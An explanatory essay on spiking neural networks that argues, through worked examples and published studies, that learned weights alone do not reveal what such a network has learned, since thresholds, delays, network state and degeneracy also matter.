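# Why reading synaptic weights does not reveal what a large spiking neural network has learned

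## What does it mean to read the synapses of a spiking network?

A spiking neural network is a computer model, or sometimes a chip, in which simulated neurons communicate by brief pulses, much as nerve cells do. Neuroscientists build such networks to study how brains compute. Engineers build them because neurons that stay silent most of the time use little energy. Like other neural networks, they learn from examples. Learning mostly changes the strengths of the connections between neurons, which form a large table of numbers. It is usually very hard to tell from this table what a trained network will do, and only partly because the table is so large.

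### Spikes, synapses and a model neuron

A spike is a brief pulse that a neuron sends to the neurons it connects to. All spikes are the same size, so a neuron can convey information only through whether and when it fires. A synapse is the connection between two neurons, and its synaptic weight is the number that sets how strongly a spike in the first neuron pushes the second towards or away from firing.

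A common choice of model neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly forgets them, and fires when the sum reaches a threshold. The running sum stands for the membrane potential of a nerve cell, the voltage across its outer membrane, and it follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I(t)

Here V is the membrane potential, V_rest the value it returns to without input, I(t) the input, and τ a time constant that sets how fast V decays toward V_rest. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value. Biccari (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks*, explains the equation as an electrical circuit in which a capacitor stores the incoming charge and a resistor lets it leak away.

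Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −55 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. One spike arriving through a synapse with a weight of 6 millivolts raises V to −64. The leak then shrinks the surplus as 6·e^(−t/20), leaving 3.6 millivolts after 10 milliseconds, 2.2 after 20 and 0.3 after 60. The neuron has not fired, and soon almost nothing in it shows that a spike arrived.

If three such spikes arrive 2 milliseconds apart, the surplus at the third is 6 + 5.4 + 4.9 = 16.3 millivolts, more than the 15 the neuron needs, so it fires. With the same weight of 6 but 5 milliseconds between spikes, the surplus peaks at 14.3 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

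The effect of steady input is just as uneven. For a neuron that receives a constant input I and resets to its resting value, Biccari derives an interval between spikes of τ·ln(I/(I − θ)), where θ is the distance from rest to threshold. For the neuron above, an input of 15 millivolts or less produces no spikes, however long it lasts. One more millivolt produces a spike every 55 milliseconds. Raising the input from 20 to 21 millivolts only shortens the interval from 28 milliseconds to 25.

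### Where the weights come from

In a network of any size, a training procedure sets the weights. Muhammad, Dmitruk and colleagues (2025), in *From evolution to creation of spiking neural networks using graph-based rules*, name the usual procedures: spike-timing-dependent plasticity, surrogate gradients, and evolutionary algorithms, which vary networks and select among them.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes a weight according to which of two connected neurons fired first and by how much. If a neuron keeps receiving similar inputs, the rule concentrates high weights on the inputs that reliably fire early, as Masquelier and Thorpe (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*, point out. There are many versions. In one that Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*,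 use, each synapse keeps a trace x of its sending neuron's recent activity. The trace rises by 1 with every spike from that neuron and decays in between. Whenever the receiving neuron fires, the weight w changes by

Δw = η (x − x_target)(w_max − w)^μ

where η is the learning rate, w_max the largest weight allowed, and μ controls how much the present weight matters. Suppose x_target is 0.4. If the sending neuron has fired a moment ago, x is near 1, the first bracket is about +0.6 and the weight grows. If the sending neuron has been quiet for a while, x is near 0, the bracket is about −0.4 and the weight shrinks. Every quantity in the formula belongs to one synapse and the two neurons it joins. No term stands for the task. A weight learned this way is a record of how regularly one neuron's spikes came shortly before another's, and its relation to what the whole network does is indirect.

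Reward-modulated STDP also sends every synapse the same signal for success or failure. Spike times still determine a candidate change at each synapse, but the reward scales that change, so a synapse whose spikes led up to a success gets stronger, and one whose spikes led up to a failure may weaken. Diehl and Cook mention this as a way to use STDP for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.

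Surrogate gradients come from engineering. Ordinary neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. This calculation fails for spiking neurons because their output is a step, 0 below threshold and 1 at it, and the slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The surrogate gradient method treats the step as a smooth curve during the calculation only, while the network itself goes on spiking. *Understanding Neocortical Dynamics and Computation Through Spiking Neural Network Modeling* (Zhu, 2023) dates the first direct use of backpropagation on spiking networks to 2016. Before that, researchers mostly trained a conventional network and converted it into a spiking one. Weights trained on a shared error are no easier to interpret individually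 than STDP weights, since each was adjusted to suit the values all the others had at the time.

### What a printout would contain

Diehl and Cook's network learns to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The network is modest by current standards and simple enough to describe completely, though newer work such as *C-SOM SNN* still builds on it.

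Each of the 784 pixels has its own input, which emits random spikes for 350 milliseconds at a rate proportional to the pixel's brightness, up to about 64 spikes a second. Every input connects to every neuron in a second layer. When one of those neurons fires, it triggers a partner neuron that inhibits all the others in the layer, so the neurons compete to respond. With 400 neurons in the second layer, there are 784 × 400 = 313,600 connections from pixels to neurons, and these hold all the learned weights. The connections that produce the competition do not learn, as *Stochastic binary synapses having sigmoidal cumulative distribution functions for unsupervised learning* confirms for its own copy of the design. The 400-neuron version classifies 87.0% of the test images correctly. The largest version Diehl and Cook trained has 6,400 neurons and just over five million learned weights, and its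 accuracy is 95.0%. *Neuroinspired unsupervised learning and pruning with subquantum CBRAM arrays* describes a smaller digit-recognising network, with 199,000 learned weights, that runs on experimental memory hardware.

Print the 313,600 weights at 3,000 to a page and they fill about 105 pages. Someone reading one number per second would need 87 hours. Each entry gives the strength with which one pixel drives one neuron, so a patient reader could find out which pixels excite neuron 212 the most. (In this network, the weights into a neuron even look like a digit if one arranges them as an image, which is a special case.)

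The printout would not include the neuron equation or its constants, the inhibitory wiring, the rule that turns brightness into spikes, or the firing thresholds, which adapt during training and end up different for different neurons. It would also omit which digit each neuron represents. Diehl and Cook trained the network without digit labels. They then switched learning off, presented the training images again, and labeled each neuron with the digit that made it fire most. The network's answer to a new image is the digit whose neurons fire most on average. Getting from "neuron 212 fired" to "this is a 7" therefore requires labels that came from watching the network run and are not among the 313,600 numbers in the printout.

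The printout would also leave out the network state, meaning everything that changes while the network runs, such as membrane potentials and ongoing firing. *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a text on neural networks generally, makes a similar distinction. It places long-term knowledge in the connections and their weights, and short-term knowledge in the states of the units, though some models also have temporary weights or thresholds that change quickly.

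### Looking, analysing, running

People use "reading the weights" to describe activities that have little in common. The simplest is looking at the numbers, such as by scanning a printout, colouring the large values, or plotting how many weights are near zero.

Another way to read the synapses is to analyse the weight matrix mathematically and deduce something about the network from it. The best-known success is with Hopfield networks, introduced in 1982, which store and retrieve patterns. If the weight from neuron A to neuron B always equals the weight from B to A, a mathematician can prove, without simulating the network, that it has stable states to settle into. Muhammad and colleagues call predicting a network's activity from its weights "a difficult problem". They cite progress for Hopfield networks and for one family of models whose neurons emit continuous firing rates, but know of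 none for spiking networks. They make a small start by choosing weights by rule, without training, to obtain networks of ten neurons plus an output neuron that accept one ten-letter sequence out of ten billion possible ones. This suggests that weights and function are lawfully related, at least in tiny networks designed for the purpose, though the researchers say their rules are so far conjectures from observed patterns.

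Looking and analysing both count as direct weight reading, which means drawing conclusions about behaviour from the stored weights without running the network. To run the network, a computer takes the full description and an input, advances every membrane potential by a fraction of a millisecond, checks which neurons have reached threshold, delivers their spikes, and repeats. Software such as *BindsNET* does this for a slightly simplified version of the Diehl and Cook network and plots its state as it runs. A researcher who loads the weights, runs all 10,000 test images and finds that the network mistakes some 4s for 9s has used the weights, but learned about the mistakes from the network's behaviour and could have done so just as easily without being able to inspect the weights.

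Learned behaviour here means the mapping from inputs and history to outputs or actions that training produced. Biccari writes the whole network as a function, SNN(x), which takes an input x and returns a number. The formula leaves out history because the network always starts from the same resting state. In general, history does matter, since a neuron that still holds 2.2 millivolts from an earlier spike needs less input to fire than one at rest. To remove this effect, Diehl and Cook leave 150 milliseconds of silence between images so that everything except the adaptive thresholds can decay, and they freeze the thresholds before testing. The same image can still get different answers on different occasions because the input spikes are random, but the overall score varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over ten passes through the test set.

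The mapping from images to responses covers about 10^1888 possible images, since each image has 784 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Knowing that the network consists of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons rules out very little about what it has learned, because Biccari proves that networks of such neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. A description of what the network has learned must therefore be much shorter than the full mapping but still true of it, for instance that the network ignores the corners of the image.

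### An old complaint and the claims inside it

The complaint that learned weights carry no visible meaning arose around neural networks in general, well before anyone could train large spiking ones. It starts from the premise that the weights encode the system's knowledge, which Smolensky (1988) recorded as the usual view. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of early learning machines, had already complained of a "mystique" around information supposedly spread throughout a network. *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces the objection about meaningless numbers to the epilogue they added to the book's 1988 edition, and follows it to a 2022 phrase by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, "giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers". Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, named it the Problem of Opacity: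 the knowledge in a network's coefficients "is not accessible outside that net". He suspected that even brains had never solved this, and that their parts get by with rough models of one another, built mostly from outside observation. *Reading Made-Up Minds* objects that people have gone from "can't author" to "can't understand". Nobody can write the weights by hand, but researchers have recovered a good many meaningful parts from large language models. That is a fair correction, although the essay adds that the recovery happens more in the running activity than in the weights, and language models are not spiking networks.

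For spiking networks, the complaint contains three separate claims:

1. Weights are hard for a person to read.
2. Weights without other information do not fix behaviour.
3. Behaviour cannot be computed from a complete description of the network.

Simulation shows that the claim about computation is false. The Diehl and Cook network exists only as a program, and a computer worked out its 87.0% accuracy from a complete description of its weights, thresholds, constants, wiring and input code. The input spikes are random, but we can repeat a run exactly by storing the random numbers, or estimate the probabilities of different responses by running the simulation many times. Living brains are harder to simulate only because nobody has the complete description. However, simulation doesn't summarize what a network does, because each run gives the response to only one of about 10^1888 possible images.

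Weights can still be hard to read, and how hard depends on the reader's tools as well as on the network. Zhu gives two reasons to expect difficulty. In networks with feedback, the same weights act at every time step, which makes it hard to isolate what each one contributes. Non-linear neurons also make it hard to trace an output back to the inputs that produced it. Zhu found little earlier work on interpreting spiking networks, so some of the difficulty may come from researchers' inexperience.

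Better tools could not change whether a network's weights determine its behaviour. A single pair of networks with identical weights but different responses to the same input would prove that the weights alone do not determine the response.

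## What besides the weights decides what a spiking network does?

Two neurons with the same weights can respond to different input patterns if their thresholds differ. Suppose each receives inputs A and B through synapses with a weight of 0.6, and its membrane potential starts at 0. A spike from A or B alone raises the potential to 0.6, and two spikes arriving together raise it to 1.2. A neuron with a threshold of 1.0 fires only when both spikes arrive together, so it responds to "A and B". A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 fires when either spike arrives, so it responds to "A or B".

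Halving a neuron's threshold has the same effect as doubling both its weights, so a reader could account for the threshold by expressing every weight as a multiple of it, which gives 0.6 for one neuron and 1.2 for the other. But this requires knowing the threshold as well as the weights, and Diehl and Cook's network has 400 thresholds, which adapt during training. No choice of units removes the effect of timing.

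### Delays and time constants

A spike takes time to travel from one neuron to the next, and this conduction delay can differ between synapses. In this example, the threshold is still 1.0 and both weights are still 0.6, the potential decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and input A has a delay of 5 milliseconds while input B has none. If A fires 5 milliseconds before B, the two spikes arrive together, the potential reaches 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the neuron fires. If B fires 5 milliseconds before A, B's spike arrives 10 milliseconds before A's. By the time A's spike arrives, B's contribution has shrunk to 0.6·e^(−10/5), or 0.08, so the potential peaks at about 0.68 and the neuron does not fire. Moving the delay from A to B reverses which order makes the neuron fire, without changing either weight.

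The table gives the peak potential for several settings of this neuron, all with the same weights and threshold.

| Setting | A 5 ms before B | A and B together | B 5 ms before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, time constant 5 ms | 0.82, silent | 1.20, fires | 0.82, silent |
| 5 ms delay on A, time constant 5 ms | 1.20, fires | 0.82, silent | 0.68, silent |
| 5 ms delay on B, time constant 5 ms | 0.68, silent | 0.82, silent | 1.20, fires |
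| 5 ms delay on A, time constant 30 ms | 1.20, fires | 1.11, fires | 1.03, fires |

Adding a delay changes the neuron from detecting coincidences to detecting a sequence, unless its time constant is so long that little of its potential leaks away between the spikes. In that case, the order of the spikes doesn't matter.

No choice of weights would turn a single neuron with two excitatory inputs and no delays into the sequence detector in the table's second row. If the weights are a and b, and the spikes arrive d milliseconds apart, the second spike lifts the potential to a·e^(−d/τ) + b, which is always less than a + b. A neuron that fires for A followed by B must therefore also fire when A and B arrive together, which the detector in the table does not do. Networks are less limited. Habashy, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to time*, found small networks in which weights and time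 constants together imitated a delay. A slow excitatory input and a fast inhibitory one arrive at the same moment, the inhibition fades first, and the neuron fires a millisecond late.

According to Habashy and colleagues, conduction speeds vary across real neurons by more than a factor of ten, and time constants by almost a factor of a hundred. A connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and synapses, usually contains neither and may also leave out electrical synapses.

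The builder of an artificial network chooses its delays and time constants and keeps them in a file, often as a few numbers that all the neurons share. If training then changes only the weights, whatever the network learned must be in the weights, even if nobody can interpret them without the file. Learning can be stored outside the weights only if training changes something else.

### Training the delays instead

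Grappolini and Subramoney (2023), in *Beyond Weights*, set a network's weights at random, kept them fixed, and trained only the delays. The network has 784 inputs, 800 neurons in a middle layer and 10 outputs, joined by 635,200 synapses, each with its own delay. It learned MNIST, the digit collection that Diehl and Cook used, and Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing in the same format. Each pixel brighter than mid-grey sends one spike, the simulation runs for 10 milliseconds, and the first output neuron to fire gives the answer. For comparison, they also trained the weights of the same kind of network in the usual way.

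| Test accuracy | Weights trained | Only delays trained, random weights | Only delays trained, weights limited to −10, 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 86.6% | 86.2% |

Delays can do this because each spike acts only briefly. Its effect on the receiving neuron peaks 1 millisecond after it arrives and has dropped to about 9% of the peak 4 milliseconds later. Spikes add up only if they arrive nearly together, so training can determine which pixels count jointly by delaying some of the spikes. Delay training also fitted the training images less closely than weight training did. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 92% accuracy on those images, while weight training reached more than 97%, although the two did almost equally well on new images.

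This network's weights are the same before and after training. They would also be the same if Grappolini and Subramoney had started from the same random draw and trained the network on images of clothes instead of digits. All 635,200 weights are random numbers, so any pattern in them is due to chance.

The researchers call the experiments preliminary, and both tasks are easy ones in which the input has no rhythm or order of its own. They tuned the average and spread of the random weights beforehand, so the weights were not arbitrary as a group. Their attempt to use one delay per neuron, shared by all its outgoing synapses, failed. Moving the learned content into the delays also doesn't make it easier to read, since the delays form a table the same size as the table of weights.

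In other experiments, Habashy and colleagues gave every synapse the same weight, 1 millivolt, against a threshold of 1.1, and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust only the delays and time constants. The networks were tiny, with two inputs, four to six neurons in the middle, one output and at most eighteen synapses. The tasks were six logic functions, including exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". Each input was a short sequence of spikes, for instance one spike for "no" and two in a row for "yes", and the number of output spikes gave the answer. Networks that could change only delays and time constants solved all six functions, while those that could change only weights failed on some, at least within the twenty generations of each trial. Because every weight in the first group was the same, reading the weight values would not reveal which function a network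 had learned.

When the researchers added stray spikes to the inputs or shifted existing ones, networks with constant weights performed worse than any that could adapt their weights. They also did poorly when they had to produce a particular sequence of spikes rather than just a particular number. Learning may not require adapting the weights, but adapting them seems to make it more robust.

The idea of storing information in delays goes back at least to 2013, when *Delay Learning Architectures for Memory and Classification*, by Hussain, Basu and colleagues, described the DELTRON. This design stores spike patterns by adjusting the delay of every connection and leaving the weights alone. Its designers wanted simpler hardware, and a chip that only has to delay spikes needs no circuits for multiplying. Nervous systems may do something similar. *Extending Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity to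 Learning Synaptic Delays* (2025) cites evidence that learning changes synaptic delays in living tissue. One likely mechanism is a change in myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres that affects how fast spikes travel.

When training adjusts both delays and weights, how much each contributes depends on the task. In *Exploiting heterogeneous delays for efficient computation in low-bit neural networks*, Sun, Achterberg and colleagues (2025) compared networks that learned only weights with networks that also learned one delay per neuron. Learning delays raised accuracy from 48.6% to 91.0% on spoken digits converted to spikes by a model of the ear, but only from 93.6% to 95.8% on hand gestures filmed with a camera that registers changes in brightness. Speech depends on the order of sounds, whereas much of what distinguishes the gestures remains when a whole recording is collapsed into a single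 image. The speech comparison probably overstates the benefit of delays a little, because these networks have no feedback connections and so have few other ways to retain information about earlier sounds.

In most cases, Sun and colleagues' networks with learned delays needed only the weights −1, 0 and 1 to match networks with full-precision weights and no delays. Accuracy fell when the weights could only be zero or a positive value, so it still mattered which synapses were inhibitory. Longer time constants could replace some, but not all, of the long delays.

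### Two gaits from one set of synapses

Delays and thresholds usually stay fixed while an artificial network runs, but in animals many properties of neurons change. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts by altering the ion channels through which current enters and leaves it.

In *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) made a simulated four-legged animal change gait by adjusting its neurons' ion channels. The circuit has one motor neuron for each leg and, above them, two neurons for the gallop and two for the trot. All the synapses are inhibitory. The animal gallops when the gallop neurons fire in bursts and the trot neurons fire steadily. To switch gait, a controller adjusts the ion channels so that the two pairs exchange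 roles. This worked in all 200 networks tested, which had identical connections and synaptic strengths. Their ion-channel settings differed up to fivefold, so the experiment also shows that different settings can produce the same behaviour.

The wiring still mattered. In a variant with one neuron for each gait instead of two, the researchers proved from the symmetry of the connections that a stable gallop was impossible, and in 20 simulations the legs never settled into a regular pattern. Someone reading the connections could therefore have worked out which gaits the circuit can produce, but not which one it is producing now. However, the designers built both gaits into the circuit rather than training it, so the experiment shows that fixed synapses don't fully determine behaviour, but not where a learned behaviour would be.

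### What the running network remembers

Even with every parameter fixed, what a spiking network does depends on its recent firing as well as on leftover membrane potential. Perrinet (2026), in *Working Memory with Polychronous Chains*, trained a network of 1,024 neurons to replay stored spike patterns. Every connection has 41 possible delays with a separate weight for each, about 43 million weights in all, and the network uses the last 41 time steps of activity to predict the next one. A short trigger starts one of the patterns, and each stretch of activity then leads to the next. The same weights store all the patterns, and the recent spikes determine which one the network replays. Recall was imperfect, with a score of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means no missing or surplus spikes, and it fell to 0.53 when a quarter of the trigger was wrong.

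A memory can also persist without any distinctive firing, because many synapses change for a second or so after use. In a facilitating synapse, each spike temporarily makes the following ones more effective. These changes are part of the network's state, and the stored weight is only the baseline they start from.

*Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (Diaz and Hesse, 2026) uses facilitating synapses to hold a cue. One of two groups of inputs, A or B, fires rapidly for 50 milliseconds. After a delay of 800 milliseconds, both groups fire together for another 50 milliseconds, and the network has to output +1 if the cue was A and −1 if it was B. The final burst and the weights are the same in both cases, so neither can supply the answer. The membrane potentials retain almost nothing of the cue, because their time constant is 20 milliseconds and only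 e^(−40) of a disturbance is left after the delay. The temporary boost that a synapse gets when its input neuron fires decays with a time constant of one second, so about 45% of it remains. Neurons that fired during the cue therefore still have stronger outgoing synapses when the final burst comes, and the burst has a different effect after A than after B.

Networks of 100 neurons gave the right answer in 95% of new trials. Before training, their input weights were the same for both cues, so no neuron favoured either, and training had to find weights that would make the cues leave different traces in the synapses. Networks trained with a version of backpropagation that ignored the effect of spikes on later synaptic states never did better than chance. These results are good evidence that the networks learned to store the cue in their synapses, though a more direct test would have been to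 erase the synaptic states during the delay and check whether the networks could still answer correctly.

One could say that the memory is in the weights if "weight" means a synapse's effect at a given moment, and a snapshot of those effects during the delay would reveal the cue. The stored weights, however, could reveal at most that the network is able to hold either cue. The task is also very small, with one yes-or-no decision and a fixed delay. The cue itself is not a lasting skill, though the network did learn to hold it through changes to the weights.

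### A robot that learned to avoid light

A much older experiment is more relevant to learned behaviour, because the network's weights could change and the change in behaviour apparently did not depend on their final values. Di Paolo (2003), in *Evolving spike-timing-dependent plasticity for single-trial learning in robots*, published by the Royal Society, simulated a round robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a sound sensor. The robot was supposed to drive towards lights, but if it heard a sound while approaching one, it was supposed to avoid lights from then on.

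The robot's controller had eight spiking neurons, all connected to one another. Four drove the wheels forwards and backwards, two received light, one received sound, and one had no direct link to the outside. Every synapse followed STDP throughout the robot's life. An evolutionary algorithm set the details of each synapse's learning rule and neuron properties such as thresholds and time constants, but not the weights, which started at random values each time. The robots first evolved to approach lights, then to back away when the sound accompanied every light, and then to keep avoiding lights when the sound came with fewer and fewer of them.

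Di Paolo chose the task because it seemed poorly suited to STDP, which responds to spikes a few tens of milliseconds apart and normally needs many repetitions. The robot had to change its behaviour permanently after one encounter, and the best robot did. Without the sound, it approached 30 lights in a row, although there were never more than six during evolution. When a sound accompanied the first light, it avoided the others and showed no sign of forgetting.

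To check whether the sound worked by rearranging the weights, Di Paolo ran the same controller with and without it and compared each weight over time, averaging over ten pairs of runs. Most weights stayed in the same part of their range in both conditions. The clearest differences were in the two synapses from the sound neuron to the neurons that drive the left and right wheels backwards. Di Paolo attributes much of the remaining difference to changes in firing. STDP continually adjusts weights to recent spikes, so a network that fires differently will end up with somewhat different weights, whether or not those differences affect its behaviour.

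The firing patterns differed far more. While the robot approached lights, its neurons fired in the irregular way typical of robots evolved only for that purpose. When it sensed the sound, several neurons fired rapidly for as long as the sound lasted, and the robot backed off. In the recording Di Paolo shows, this happened twice without lasting effect. The third time, rapid firing spread through the whole network within a few seconds and continued after the sound stopped. The "single trial" was thus one encounter with a light, during which the robot sensed the sound more than once. From then on, the light sensors had little influence on where the robot went, but without them it lost the rapid firing and moved more slowly.

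The rapid firing depended on precise timing. When Di Paolo shuffled spikes within 5-millisecond windows, the robot began to flee but soon went back to approaching lights. Its ordinary light-seeking continued even when he shuffled spikes within 50-millisecond windows.

Di Paolo then took the weights from the end of long runs of light-seeking and of avoidance, froze them, and tested each set in both conditions. Performance fell in all four combinations, and the size of the drop depended little on which condition the weights came from. In the avoidance test, the weights from light-seeking did slightly better than those from avoidance. If the weights stored the choice between approach and avoidance, each set should have worked best in its own condition.

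The body of the paper says that the final weights carry "little information" about which behaviour the robot is performing, which is more accurate than the abstract's "no information". Two synapses had visibly different weights in the two conditions, so someone who knew which two to look at could guess the robot's behaviour more often than chance. The exchange cannot settle how much information the weights carry, because it tests whether they produce the behaviour, and a weight can correlate with a behaviour without producing it.

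The exchange also compares two robots that were both impaired by having their weights frozen. In the avoidance condition, the robot with frozen weights still reached the lights but took longer. The test therefore shows only that neither set of final weights was sufficient for avoidance, not that the two sets were interchangeable in a working robot. STDP seems to have been necessary to keep the rapid firing going, but Di Paolo admits that how it does so is "still far from clear". No robot with fixed weights evolved to do the task, although nothing in principle rules it out.

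Whether the robot learned in the ordinary sense is also doubtful, because a sound at any time made it switch, whether or not it was near a light. Di Paolo calls the sound a release mechanism that moves the robot from one stable mode to another, since evolution had rewarded only the switch, not an association between sound and light. The result, from eight neurons and one main example, shows that a lasting change of behaviour can consist mainly of a change in firing. Di Paolo presents it as a proof of concept and leaves open whether it extends to more complex cases.

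### Learning with frozen weights

Later networks do much better with frozen weights than Di Paolo's robot did. Subramoney, Bellec and colleagues (2024), in *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*, used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, some of which have a threshold that rises whenever they fire:

A(t) = v_th + β·a(t)

Here v_th is the normal threshold, β sets the size of the effect, and a(t) jumps with each spike and then decays. In one experiment the decay took up to 3 seconds, compared with 20 milliseconds for the membrane potential. A neuron that has fired often is therefore harder to excite for some time afterwards, and the pattern of raised thresholds across the network is a record of recent events.

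Backpropagation first adjusts the weights over many related tasks, so that the network becomes good at learning new tasks of that kind. The weights then stay fixed, and the network has to learn a task it has never encountered. In one experiment, the tasks were sine curves with the same frequency but different heights and horizontal shifts. A network of 100 neurons received one point of the curve every 20 milliseconds, predicted its value, and received the correct value one step later. Its average squared error was 0.20, compared with 4.03 for a straight line fitted to the points.

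The researchers then saved the complete network state at several moments, restarted the simulation from each saved state, and recorded the network's output for every possible input. Before the first example, the outputs already formed a sine curve of the right frequency. After one example, the curve was close to the correct one. When four examples happened to lie almost on a straight line, the network still produced a sine curve. The weights were the same in every case, so the differences between the curves came entirely from the state.

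The experiment also separates the roles of the weights and the state unusually clearly. The weights contain what all the tasks have in common, which is that the answer is a sine of a certain frequency. The state contains what is specific to the current task, so even a perfect reading of the weights would not reveal it. The same was true of a network of 400 neurons that had to find a hidden goal in an arena. The goal was always at the edge and stayed put during each two-second episode, and the weights came to encode both facts during training. The goal's location in a particular episode could only be in the state.

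Other versions adapted within about 600 milliseconds to a simulated arm of unfamiliar length and mass, or stored three new patterns of 25 bits after seeing each once. The network that stored patterns later filled in missing parts with 97% of the bits correct. Accuracy fell to 78% after it deleted one pattern on command, and it could carry out these steps only in the order it had practised. These memories also fade quickly. Unless new spikes renew it, a threshold with a time constant of 3 seconds loses 96% of its rise within 10 seconds. Subramoney and colleagues expect that brains work on both timescales, with new information appearing first in thresholds and other slow variables, and some of it moving into the synapses later.

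### How often learning bypasses the weights

Spiking networks that learn without changing their weights are rare. Habashy and colleagues write that most spiking networks learn only through weights and biases (constants added to a neuron's input). Subramoney and colleagues find that biologically plausible models have concentrated on STDP and other changes to synapses. *Delay Neural Networks (DeNN) for exploiting temporal information in event-based datasets* (2025) mentions only one network that has no weights and learns purely through delays, a 2022 design by Hananel Hazan and colleagues, and describes its accuracy as low. Networks with random or constant weights add a few more cases. These are researchers' impressions of their field, not counts, but they agree. Anand Subramoney is an author of both the delay-only study and the frozen-weight study, which also suggests that such work is rare.

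Training delays alongside weights is more common. *Efficient Event-based Delay Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Mészáros, Knight and Nowotny, 2025), for example, presents a method for calculating exactly how a small change in any weight or delay would alter the error, including in networks with feedback. The method is up to 26 times faster than the leading earlier one, so networks with trained delays may become more common. Part of what these networks learn is stored in their delays rather than their weights, and for tasks like speech that part may be large.

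The networks that learn with frozen weights acquired that ability through earlier weight training. Subramoney and colleagues' sine network went through 5,000 rounds of weight training, with 100 curves in each, before it could learn a new curve without further weight changes. Diaz and Hesse's network needed 3,000 rounds before it could hold a cue. For most spiking networks, then, the weights contain nearly all of what training changed, and the builder's file supplies the rest. Someone with both the weights and the file has the necessary information but still has to work out what the network learned.

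## Why can very different weights produce the same behaviour?

Networks with very different weights often do the same thing, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This means an observer can't reliably identify what a network does by comparing its weights with a catalogue of networks whose behaviour is already known, because the new network may behave like one in the catalogue without having similar weights.

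Weights determine a network's behaviour despite degeneracy, just as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2 each have one answer even though both make 7. Simulating two very different networks therefore gives the correct behaviour for each. But an observer can't infer from a difference in weights that two networks behave differently, or work out a network's weights from its behaviour.

### Renumbering and rescaling

The 400 competing neurons in Diehl and Cook's digit network are all wired in the same way. If a programmer swaps neuron 17 with neuron 212, and moves each one's 784 weights, threshold, inhibitory partner and digit label along with it, the network gives the same answers, but 1,568 weights change position in the table. There are 400! ways to number the neurons, or about 6 × 10^868, and each gives a table of weights that produces the same behaviour.

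In a layer like this, an analyst can easily undo the renumbering. To compare two tables, they measure how much each neuron in one differs from each neuron in the other, which takes 160,000 comparisons, and a standard algorithm then finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. The task is harder if the neurons also have learned connections to one another, because renumbering then rearranges the rows and columns of the table together. For such networks, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, define the distance between two tables W₁ and W₂ as

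d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P is a renumbering and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. When they shuffled a network's neurons and compared it with the original, their software found the right numbering and the distance was 0. An exact copy is the easiest case, though. For two separately trained networks, the search could miss the best match and overstate the distance.

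Rescaling a neuron's incoming weights, threshold and reset value together also leaves behaviour exactly the same. Doubling all of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron's incoming weights doubles its input, and therefore its potential measured from rest, at every moment. If the threshold and reset value, also measured from rest, double too, the neuron fires at the same times. The earlier neuron, with weights of 6 millivolts and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, fired after three spikes in quick succession. With weights of 12 and a threshold of 30, its potential rises twice as far and it fires at the same moment. The rest of the network is unaffected because all spikes are the same size.

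The factor can be any positive number and can differ between neurons, so infinitely many tables are equivalent. An analyst who knows the thresholds can undo the rescaling by dividing each weight by the threshold, as with the "A and B" and "A or B" neurons.

The neuron model determines which of these symmetries exist. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (Saini and Narayanan, 2025) simulates spiking neurons in which the current through a synapse depends on the receiving neuron's present potential. Multiplying such a neuron's weights, threshold and reset by the same factor changes its spikes. Linear networks, whose neurons produce continuous values and have no threshold, have more symmetries than spiking ones. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) describes two. One can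 rotate the whole network, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons, or multiply its output weights and divide its input weights by the same factor, without changing its behaviour. The paper removes both symmetries by fixing the output weights in advance. Rotating a spiking network does change its behaviour, because each neuron spikes when its own potential reaches its own threshold.

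### Counting the free directions

Two networks can still differ after an analyst has undone all the renumbering and rescaling, because a task usually places fewer demands on a network than the network has weights. Suppose a neuron with 784 inputs has to give a particular response to each of 100 images. In a simple model without spikes or a threshold, each requirement is an equation

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ = y

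where the x's are the brightnesses of the pixels, the w's are the weights and y is the required response. If none of the 100 equations follows from the others, there remain 784 − 100 = 684 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any of the responses. One might be to change the weight of a pixel that is black in all 100 images. If two pixels are equally bright in every image, another is to raise the weight of one and lower the other by the same amount. Most free directions change hundreds of weights at once.

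The argument also works for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that always receives the same input spikes. Each input spike's effect decays but stays proportional to the weight of its synapse, so the neuron's potential at any moment is also a weighted sum. Requiring the neuron to reach its threshold exactly 40 milliseconds after the start gives one equation of the same kind. Resets only add a known amount to the potential if the neuron's earlier spikes came at the right times.

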